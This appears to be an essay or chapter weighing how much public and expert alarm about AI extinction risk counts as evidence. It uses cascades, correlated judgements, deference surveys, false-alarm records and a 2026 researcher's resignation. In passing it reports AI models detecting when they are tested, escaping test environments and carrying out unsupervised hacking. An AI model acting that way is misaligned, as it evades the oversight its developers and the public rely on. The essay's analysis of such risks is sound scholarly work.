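Face-to-face debate may also make people defend their positions or defer to whoever has the most status. The Delphi method tries to avoid this by having experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. It comes close to collecting both estimates from each expert, since people give their first answers before they see the panel's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study with MIT researchers, used the method with 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and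 214 of the experts stayed to the end.

From a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts assessed the ones they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave a 21.5% probability that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, and 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are weak evidence about extinction. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may also be more worried than other experts, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

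After three rounds, the panel largely agreed on who would suffer most from AI's harms and who should prevent them, but still differed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve such disagreements, but that approach narrowed the gap only a little in the 2023 study.

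## How many independent judgements stand behind the attention

In September 2026, millions of people read the same few posts within days and could see how many others had read them. Experts on a Delphi panel, by contrast, give their first-round opinions in isolation. To learn something from the public's alarm, a researcher needs to know how many of these people made up their own minds.

### Counting correlated opinions

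Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity. Their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one person's error reveals nothing about another's, which is the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes. If *r* is 1, everyone makes the same error. The average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

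independent estimates. The formula comes from comparing variances. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of *n* correlated estimates has an error with variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent estimates has one with variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of opinions.

| Number of people | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
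|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A thousand judgements count as about ten independent ones if the correlation between them, *r*, is 0.1, and as about two if it is 0.5. Adding more judgements hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

In the formula, *r* is the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions. A thousand people who all say that Paris is the capital of France agree because they are right. So agreement about AI risk doesn't prove that people copied each other. Nobody can measure *r* for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but a researcher can ask whether the worried people read the same books and talk to the same colleagues, and so would probably make the same mistakes.

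Real opinions also come in clusters. Ten close colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.22 independent opinions, and ten more people from the same office would raise this to only 1.23. An equally good judge whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add a whole opinion, provided the researcher gives that outsider enough weight. If she averages all eleven estimates equally, she gets only about 1.5 opinions, because the colleagues receive ten-elevenths of the weight.

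### Followers who copy and followers who check

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a novice who hears experts disagree and wonders whether to side with the larger group. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once the novice knows the guru's opinion, she learns nothing more from his followers, however many there are. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people who each accepted it without question gives her no more evidence than hearing it from one of them.

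Goldman put this in terms of likelihood ratios. If the guru and a follower both believe a claim, the combined ratio is the guru's own ratio multiplied by

P(follower believes it | guru believes it, and it is true) ÷ P(follower believes it | guru believes it, and it is false).

For a slavish follower both probabilities are the same, so the fraction is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to reject the guru's claim when it is false than when it is true. Goldman didn't require her to be fully independent of the guru. She can get the idea from him and still add evidence, as long as she checks it with some skill.

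The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), argued that uncritical followers sometimes add evidence. People who can't judge a claim may still be good at choosing whom to believe. A patient who knows no medicine might have picked her doctor after asking many people about him, so her trust is some evidence that he is competent. Coady also gave rumours more weight as evidence than Goldman did, because many people may have each judged a rumour plausible before passing it on.

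Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a person's agreement can add evidence even when all her information came from someone else, as long as she watches for signs that the speaker is unreliable and drops the belief if she meets evidence against it. The agreement adds nothing only if she gives up her own judgement altogether.

Goldman could accept much of this, since followers who choose or check well discriminate between true and false claims. The disagreement is mostly about how common such followers are, which a researcher can't tell from a count of people who repeated a warning.

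A researcher also can't see who declined to repeat a warning. Suppose each reader repeats a warning with probability 60% if it is true and 40% if it is false. If ten readers independently repeat it, the odds that it is true go up by a factor of 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. But if another ten read it carefully and decide against repeating it, each of those decisions multiplies the odds by 40/60, and the two groups cancel exactly. Social networks show how many people shared a post, but not how many considered it and concluded it was wrong.

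### Information cascades

People can stop adding evidence even if each of them is perfectly rational. Abhijit Banerjee explained how in a 1992 paper, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch did so in another that year.

In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A is slightly more likely to be better, and each person then gets a private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first. The next diner sees him go to A. His tip and hers cancel out, so she falls back on the slight initial preference for A. She would have gone to A whichever restaurant her tip favoured, so the people behind her learn nothing from her choice. They all reason as she did and go to A, even though 99 of the 100 tips favoured B.

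Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch studied a similar process. Suppose people take turns announcing whether an AI system is dangerous. Before any testing, they think danger and safety are equally likely. Each person has privately run one test that gives the right answer two times in three. They can hear earlier verdicts but can't see the test results behind them.

Alice goes first and announces whatever her test indicated. Bob can work out her result from her verdict. If his test agrees with hers, he repeats her verdict. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel out, so he tosses a coin.

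Suppose Alice and Bob both say "dangerous". The probability of this is 5/9 if the system is dangerous and 2/9 if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio is 2.5. Carol's own test indicates that the system is safe, which halves the odds, but they still favour danger by 1.25 to 1, so she also says "dangerous", against her own evidence. Dan knows that Carol would have said this whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her. He is therefore in the same position as she was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally set aside their own information and copy those before them.

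If Alice and Bob disagree, Carol knows that their tests gave opposite results, and she starts afresh as Alice did. So each pair has a 5/9 chance of starting a cascade on the right answer, a 2/9 chance of starting one on the wrong answer and a 2/9 chance of leaving the matter open for the next pair. The group eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability

(2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7,

or about 29%. One person relying on her own test would be wrong 33% of the time, so the whole group does barely better than Alice alone. Three people who voted in secret and went with the majority would be wrong only 26% of the time.

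An outsider who sees a thousand people in such a cascade say "dangerous" should multiply her odds by 2.5, because only Alice's and Bob's verdicts carried any information. If she started at 10%, she should move to about 22%. If she treated the verdicts as a thousand independent tests, she would become practically certain.

Cascades are also fragile. A crowd that looks unanimous can change its mind after a small piece of news, because the people in it know how little evidence they rest on. Suppose somebody publishes one more test result, and it indicates safety. The odds fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and the next person whose own test indicates safety will now say so.

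People in the model can say only one of two things. If they announced exact probabilities, no information would be lost. Alice would say 67% after an alarming test, and Bob would then say 80% if his test was also alarming and 50% if it wasn't, so Carol could work out both results. A researcher therefore learns more from a scientist who gives a number and explains how he reached it than from another signature on a statement.

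### Do real people behave this way?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 with groups of six students. In their main design they secretly chose one of two urns. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held the reverse. Each student in turn drew a ball in private, put it back and publicly guessed the urn, earning $2 if correct. In 56 rounds the early guesses leaned far enough one way that later students should have ignored their own draws. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, some of them on the wrong urn.

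Later experiments suggest that people copy less than the theory predicts. In 2010 the economist Georg Weizsäcker combined data from 13 such experiments. He found that when participants would have done better to follow others against their own information, they did so less than half the time. On average they gave up their own view only when the odds against it were above 2 to 1. This lost them money, but it meant their choices revealed more of their private information, so the choices of a real crowd may contain more information than those of a perfectly rational one.

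In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich for numerical estimates instead of yes-or-no guesses. The six questions were about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders there had been in a year. The students sat in groups of 12, answered each question five times, and were paid for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' answers for some questions, the group's average for others, and every answer for the rest.

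When students saw others' answers, their own answers became more alike, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. As the range of answers narrowed, the truth more often lay near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident. An outsider who took agreement and confidence as signs of accuracy would have trusted the students more after they had influenced each other, even though they deserved no more trust than before.

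The psychologist Simon Farrell replied in the same journal that individual students did benefit, because those who were far off moved closer to the truth. So it can make sense for each person to listen to others even if an observer who averages their answers gains nothing. The same conflict led Sam Clarke to ask people to say whom they were deferring to.

Whether a group's estimate improves also depends on who influences whom. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested this in a larger online experiment with 1,360 participants, published in 2017. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average tended to improve, because people with accurate estimates revised them less and pulled others towards the truth. When one person was connected to everybody else, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this brought it closer to the truth. Public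 attention in September 2026 looked much more like the second arrangement, with one resignation letter at the centre.

### Availability cascades

In the models of Banerjee and of Bikhchandani and colleagues, everyone reasons correctly. In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less rational process, which they called an availability cascade. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When a danger is in the news, examples come to mind easily and it seems more likely, so people talk about it more, which leads to more coverage.

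They added that people care about their reputations, so someone who doubts the danger may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, and someone who isn't sure may express alarm to fit in. Each silence makes the apparent agreement stronger. Activists, companies and politicians can set off such a cascade on purpose by publicising a vivid case.

An information cascade may collapse after one piece of contrary news, because everybody in it knows the evidence is thin. An availability cascade can last longer, because people in it count the same report again each time they hear it, and those with contrary evidence may not want to mention it.

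Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that none of this requires the claim to be false. A cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, in which case the fact that the warning spread has a likelihood ratio of 1. Calling September's alarm a cascade is therefore not an argument that AI is safe, and the researcher still has whatever evidence the original warning contained.

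Fear for their reputations can also keep people from giving a warning. If AI researchers once hid their fears to avoid sounding like cranks, their public statements understated their concern, and some would speak up once doing so became respectable. Others might speak up then only because alarm had become fashionable. An outsider would see the same wave of statements either way, so she can learn more from people who said the same thing when it was unpopular.

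### Whom forum users follow

Clarke suspected that estimates of AI timelines came from about ten people, but this was partly a guess. In October 2022 he tested it by asking users of two forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, to name the three people they deferred to most on the subject, and 91 people replied.

The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own judgement, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky made similar assumptions and all had links to the funder Open Philanthropy, so Clarke tried counting them as one source.

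Some people who answered "my own judgement" may also have been deferring to others. One forum user who commented on the results suspected that he had given that answer too eagerly. He thought his intuitions owed at least as much to the people around him as to evidence, and he could trace some of them to dates that Cotra and Kokotajlo had given. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to those named more often.

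The sample was small and people chose whether to take part, so it can't represent everyone who worries about AI. The question was also about when advanced AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. Still, a researcher who hears the same view from thirty people in this community should ask how many of them got it from Cotra. If the thirty people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, their views count as slightly under two independent judgements.

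### Why one resignation travelled so far

Before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, others had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences.

| Who resigned | Date | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 115 million |

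The figures for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg, and the one for Coxon comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leike had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, and Sharma worked on safeguards. Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code. His post received about 19 times as many views as Leike's, but views don't measure how much evidence a post contains.

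Lichtenberg exaggerates in calling Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. Leike complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, whereas Coxon said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But Geoffrey Hinton, who was far better known than Coxon, had also warned of catastrophe when he left Google in 2023.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the audience had changed. American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of people opposed having one nearby. As a result, many readers were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. Anger about electricity bills could easily make people share a post about AI escaping human control, but it is not evidence that AI will escape.

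Luck may have contributed as well. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands and chose which to download. Some participants saw no download counts. The rest were divided into eight groups and saw only their own group's counts. Good songs seldom did very badly and bad ones seldom did very well, but success otherwise varied widely between groups. A song that ranked 26th out of 48 on its merits came first in one group and 40th in another. Coxon's post might have had a few million views if different people had seen it in the first hour.

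### What Coxon knew

Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He mentioned that models often detect when they are being tested, which AI companies had already published, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents, which had been public for weeks. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction.

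So he did not resign because of a frightening secret. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the word whistleblower and describes himself as saying in public what AI researchers discuss in private. He could add a report of those discussions. In his posts, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces, he wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and admit them in private. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

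This is evidence about what employees believe, and only indirectly about the danger. It also counters the theory that companies pretend to be afraid to advertise their products. Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he gave up money to say it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but it is hard to see how accusing the company of gambling with people's lives would make those shares more valuable. His sacrifice is a good reason to think he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

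His worries came from familiar sources. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later joined a London group of rationalists, part of the online community where many of the arguments about AI risk developed. While at OpenAI, he noticed that safety researchers were leaving, including Kokotajlo, one of the people Clarke's respondents most often deferred to. After deciding to resign, he asked members of the AI safety community for advice, and they quickly spread his posts.

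On the other hand, he doesn't fit Goldman's description of a slavish follower. A former colleague described him to the newspaper as a normal researcher with typical concerns, and a friend had once tried and failed to talk him out of pretraining work. He had known the arguments for years but kept building more powerful models. His change of mind in 2026 suggests that he had checked those arguments against what he saw at work, as Lackey's careful listener would. His resignation is therefore more informative than one from someone who had always expected disaster.

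### The colleagues

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting an AI far more capable than people to do what they intend. Hubinger directs the research that would produce such a plan, so he knows better than almost anyone whether one exists, and his statement that there isn't one yet is first-hand evidence.

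The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) cautions that Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate of an unprecedented event, not a measurement. According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, he thinks current models pose relatively little risk and worries about future systems that improve themselves. Nobody has tested those systems, inside Anthropic or anywhere else, so his estimate must depend heavily on arguments that outsiders can read.

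Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Their greater concern matters a lot if it comes from seeing alarming evidence that junior employees don't see. But Anthropic's founders set up the company partly because they were worried about AI, so its most senior people may have been the most worried from the start. Marks's other points, such as the escapes from test environments and the lack of a reliable way to align AI, were already public.

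Joe Benton called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Lichtenberg describes Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but Hindustan Times reports that he had left in late August for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He and Coxon had also been on Britain's International Mathematical Olympiad team together. Benton probably knew enough about Anthropic to confirm the account, but he and Coxon did not reach the same view from different starting points.

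Paul Christiano also backed the warning. In Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, he says he now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. A researcher who respects his judgement might reasonably move towards his view. However, he was among the six most common answers in Clarke's survey, so many other people will also move towards his view, and she shouldn't move further because they did.

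In July 2026, before Coxon spoke out, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing AI development. They can't have been copying him. But the signers included Marks and others who later supported Coxon, and a person can want slower development without thinking extinction is likely.

The estimates are similar. Hinton and Elon Musk have both given odds of 10% to 20%, and Hubinger says more than 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that machine learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 typically answered 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. These people may have judged the danger separately and agreed, or they may have settled on a round number that sounds serious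 but not certain, much as Lorenz's students moved towards the answers they saw.

### The politicians

Politicians responded within about two days and were open about their sources. Senator Ted Cruz said on television that he had read all of Coxon's thread and that it reminded him of Musk's estimate on his podcast the year before. Senator Bernie Sanders pointed out in Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* that the people building AI admit the danger. Representative Lori Trahan mentioned the resignations and the models that had broken out of their laboratories.

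All of this had been in the news, so by Goldman's test these statements add almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Several of the politicians also already held their positions. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill the week before Coxon resigned, and Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already wanted to pass.

Coady might give Cruz a little more weight than the others. Cruz had supported a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, so he wasn't looking for reasons to regulate, and he still found Coxon credible. But no one has shown that senators are good at judging pretraining researchers, so his alarm is much better evidence about what Congress might do than about AI risk.

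### The critics

The people who dismissed Coxon need the same scrutiny. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a conference that Coxon's comments were untrue, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, and a slowdown would cost it a lot of money. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change. He was right that training models doesn't make anyone an expert on catastrophe, but running a company that distributes them doesn't either.

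The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the summer's hacks involved an unusual kind of system, in which a program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out, with hacking tools, few safety checks and no supervision for days. He thought companies could stop building such systems. He also doubted that they could become superintelligent, and said that many computer scientists outside Silicon Valley agreed. A researcher can directly examine his argument about how the systems work. Before counting the other computer scientists as further evidence, she has to ask how many of them reached their view independently, as she would with employees of Anthropic.

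### How far the researcher should move

Suppose the researcher puts the probability of the catastrophe at 10% and doesn't yet know what people inside AI companies think. She judges that a sincere warning from one well-placed insider is 1.5 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Coxon's warning alone would take her to about 14%. If she treated Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton as four independent witnesses, she would multiply her odds by 1.5 four times and reach 36%.

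If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four count as 1.6 independent witnesses, and her estimate should rise only to about 17.5%. Adding a thousand more insiders with the same correlation would raise the effective number only to about two and her estimate to about 20%. The 1.5 and the 0.5 are guesses, but the ceiling doesn't depend on how many people read the posts or how many senators quoted them.

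Most AI safety researchers already knew that many Anthropic employees were worried, so they should change their beliefs less than this. They could learn more from a worried engineer at a company that hires few people for their views on safety, especially if the engineer had never read Bostrom and had no rationalist friends.

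## Whether public attention follows real danger

Even if everyone who worried about AI in September 2026 had formed their opinion independently, their worry would be evidence of danger only if people worry about real dangers more often than unreal ones. The historical record on this is mixed. In the 1940s, doctors and parents feared that radio dramas were harming children, while leaded petrol, a more serious danger, received less attention.

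### Two rates

A researcher who wants to learn from public attention has to estimate how often real dangers attract it and how often false ones do. In *Risk management and precaution*, Hrudey and Leiss (2003) treat false positives (alarms about harmless things) and false negatives (dangers that people miss) as equally inevitable when people screen evidence of hazards.

Suppose 60% of real dangers and 30% of unreal ones attract wide attention. A researcher considers 100 proposed dangers and gives each a 10% chance of being real. About ten are real, and six of those attract attention, as do 27 of the 90 unreal ones. Six of the 33 dangers that attract attention are therefore real, so learning that a danger has attracted attention should raise her estimate from 10% to about 18%. Of the 67 that don't attract attention, four are real, so a lack of attention should lower her estimate to about 6%.

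Other rates give quite different results.

| Real dangers that attract attention | Unreal dangers that attract attention | Her estimate after attention | Her estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 95% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| 40% | 60% | 7% | 14% |

In the last row, people are drawn to dramatic dangers and overlook dull ones, so attention is a sign of safety.

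Before 2023, sceptics could argue that if AI really threatened everyone, governments and leading scientists would be talking about it. This argument assumes that real dangers attract attention more often than unreal ones do. If so, attention is evidence of danger. With the rates in the first row, a sceptic who started at 10% would have lowered her estimate to 6% because of the silence. Once governments and leading scientists began talking about the danger, she should have raised her estimate to 18%, not just back to 10%, because 10% was her estimate before she knew whether anyone would take notice.

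A researcher can consistently give silence more weight than attention. If she thinks the public notices nearly every real danger and about half of the unreal ones, as in the second row, silence lowers her estimate by nine points and attention raises it by only six. But attention should leave her estimate unchanged only if the public notices real and unreal dangers at the same rate, and in that case the earlier silence should not have changed it either.

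### The record of false alarms

In 2013 the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* included Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review of alleged false alarms about health and the environment. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. They checked each case against scientific reviews by international bodies or, where there were none, reviews by national bodies and in journals.

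A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later science had shown with at least "high confidence", which starts at 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
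| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner's review counted four false positives in 88 cases, but it was about regulation, so it can leave out false alarms among the public. In 1998, a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner don't count the scare as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. It is still a clear case of public attention that didn't follow real danger.

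The share of real dangers in the list depends heavily on how one counts the unregulated and undecided cases. Leaving both out, 28 risks were real and four were false positives, so the share is 88%. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false lowers it to 65%, and counting the 32 undecided cases as false too lowers it to 37%. The list includes only alarms that somebody had dismissed, so these percentages leave out alarms that nobody disputed.

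Some critics think even 28 is too many. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to an earlier publication of the same review, Cox (2007) objected that its criteria could label nonexistent risks as real. He said it had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. Monosodium glutamate, the flavouring, is among the 28. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complained on Cambridge Network that the report was political and its definition of a false positive too strict. The Alliance also wrongly stated that the review had left the vaccine question open.

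The swine flu case is the most similar of the four to AI risk, because experts raised the alarm by extrapolating from a small sign. In January 1976 a new virus, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. As Hansen and Tickner describe, several theories about flu cycles suggested that an epidemic would follow. President Ford called in the country's leading specialists, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. No epidemic came, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease.

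That unanimous vote was weaker evidence than an outsider in March 1976 might have thought. Many of the scientists believed Ford had already made up his mind, and the one adviser who had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer got no proper hearing. Hansen and Tickner still think vaccinating everyone may have been reasonable given what people knew, since the flu could have killed millions. A 10% chance of a pandemic might well have justified the programme, so the programme was not proof that officials expected one.

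### Warnings that made the news

The sociologist Allan Mazur looked for signs, visible from the start of a controversy, that could distinguish true warnings from false ones. According to "True Warnings and False Alarms", a review of his book in *Resources*, he used decades of hindsight to judge 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971. Eighteen of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

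So the odds that one of these warnings was true were 18 to 13. The 31 controversies alone don't show how much the attention contributed to those odds, because that depends on the odds for all warnings of the period, including those that never became controversies. If half of all warnings were true, attention multiplied the odds by only 1.4. If one in ten was true, it multiplied them by about 12.5, and if three-quarters were true, attention made a warning less likely to be true.

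Mazur's comparison of the controversies with one another is more useful. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were just as likely to be true as those that got routine coverage. So once a danger is a public controversy, a thousand more articles should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

Warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if they came from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more often true if no other health scares were in the news at the time. By these standards, the alarm of September 2026 looks less likely to be true, since it began with a resignation and reached a public already angry about data centres and worried about hacking. But Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which Hansen and Tickner class as a real risk, also failed both tests. She was writing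 as a journalist, and other scares were fresh in her readers' minds. Mazur's signs are at best a weak guide to AI, because they are based on only 31 cases, all about health and more than fifty years old.

### Panics about new technology

Sceptics often compare the fear of AI to earlier fears of new technology. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a cycle with four stages. People start to worry about a technology as it becomes popular. Politicians take up the worry, often to their own benefit, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they begin almost from scratch. Before they reach firm conclusions, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it.

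American households had 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared these children to alcoholics. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's bad behaviour, and politicians restricted what comics could contain, but adolescent aggression did not go away. People later had similar worries about television, video games and social media.

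If popular technologies regularly set off panics, AI would probably have set one off whether or not it was dangerous. This raises the rate at which unreal dangers attract attention. If that rate is 60%, the same as for real dangers, the researcher should keep the probability of danger at 10% after any amount of coverage. In Orben's account, people stopped worrying about radio when they had something newer to worry about, and the evidence never settled these worries. If the public loses interest in AI risk in 2028, the researcher may learn as little from that as from its earlier alarm.

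However, Orben chose her examples because they were panics, so they can't show how many technologies arrived without causing a panic. She also doesn't claim that every fear was baseless. A writer she quotes from 1935 listed the car among the inventions that had alarmed parents. The writer was thinking of family life, but cars have also killed tens of millions of people.

The people who fear extinction from AI also differ from the critics in a typical moral panic. Orben notes that those critics usually fear for somebody else, such as children, and seem to consider themselves immune. People who fear extinction fear for themselves as well. The people who built radios also didn't warn that radio might kill its users, whereas Hinton and Hubinger have given a similar warning about AI. Orben's cycle fits a parent worried about chatbots and homework much better than it fits Hinton or Hubinger.

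### Dangers that people missed

The other chapters of the European Environment Agency report describe many dangers that people ignored for too long. In 1925 experts warned that adding lead to petrol would probably harm people's health. American companies did it anyway, and the practice spread around the world. For decades almost all research on leaded petrol came from the industry or from scientists it paid. Countries didn't begin to phase it out until the 1970s.

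In Japan, doctors officially identified Minamata disease in 1956 and traced it to waste from a chemical factory. The government took no action to stop the pollution or to keep people from eating the contaminated fish. It did not acknowledge that methylmercury was the cause until 1968, after the company had stopped using the process that produced it.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their figures can't establish this, because the editors and their advisers picked the case studies instead of drawing a sample. The cases do show that a real danger can go without effective public attention for decades even when specialists know about it, and that this can happen because a company with something to lose controls most of the information. AI companies also control a lot of information about their models, but the heads of several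 have announced that their product may be catastrophic, which is hard to explain if lead is the right comparison.

### The smoke-filled room

People can also fail to react to a danger they can see. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. When three ordinary students sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, even though it became thick enough to make them cough.

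If each student in a group of three had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, about 98% of the groups would have reported it. Only 38% did. Silence from a group can therefore be less reassuring than silence from one person. Suppose harmless vapour would go unreported 95% of the time, whether students were alone or in groups of three. Someone outside the room who thinks there is a 10% chance of fire should lower that to about 3% if a lone student says nothing, but only to about 7% if three students say nothing.

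In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky used this experiment to explain why so few people were acting on AI risk. He thought the students had been afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, and he couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. But an alarm helps because everyone who hears it knows that it is now acceptable to leave. He expected no such alarm for AI because the signs would always be open to dispute, so people waiting for one would wait too long.

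Specialists may not get a clear signal either. Yudkowsky pointed out that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two flew in 1903. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* adds that people had proposed signs that human-level AI was close, such as a machine winning at chess or Go, or passing a Turing test. Machines then did these things without convincing most people that it was close.

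September 2026 came closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had expected, because within weeks it became respectable for a senator or a minister to say they were worried. But by his account, a fire alarm shows that it is acceptable to react and is only weak evidence of a fire. Someone who accepts his explanation of the earlier silence shouldn't treat its end as strong evidence of danger.

It is also unclear whether embarrassment explains the experiment. Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a truth gas. Other people's calm may have changed what they believed as well as what they were willing to do. A private survey of AI researchers before 2023 would have revealed their worry if they were merely embarrassed to voice it, but very little worry if they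 had reassured one another. The 5% risk they typically gave in AI Impacts' 2022 survey was far higher than their public statements suggested. That fits embarrassment better, although a person can believe in a 5% risk and not think to mention it.

Katja Grace, who led that survey, criticised the fire alarm argument in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*. She pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms, and described an experiment in which participants kept filling in questionnaires while one rang. She thought that alarms work, when they do, for several reasons. For example, an alarm gives a nervous person an excuse to leave without admitting fear, and it is easier to cite than a hunch. Most of these effects come in degrees, and surveys and well-known people who had spoken out early already provided some of them for AI risk.

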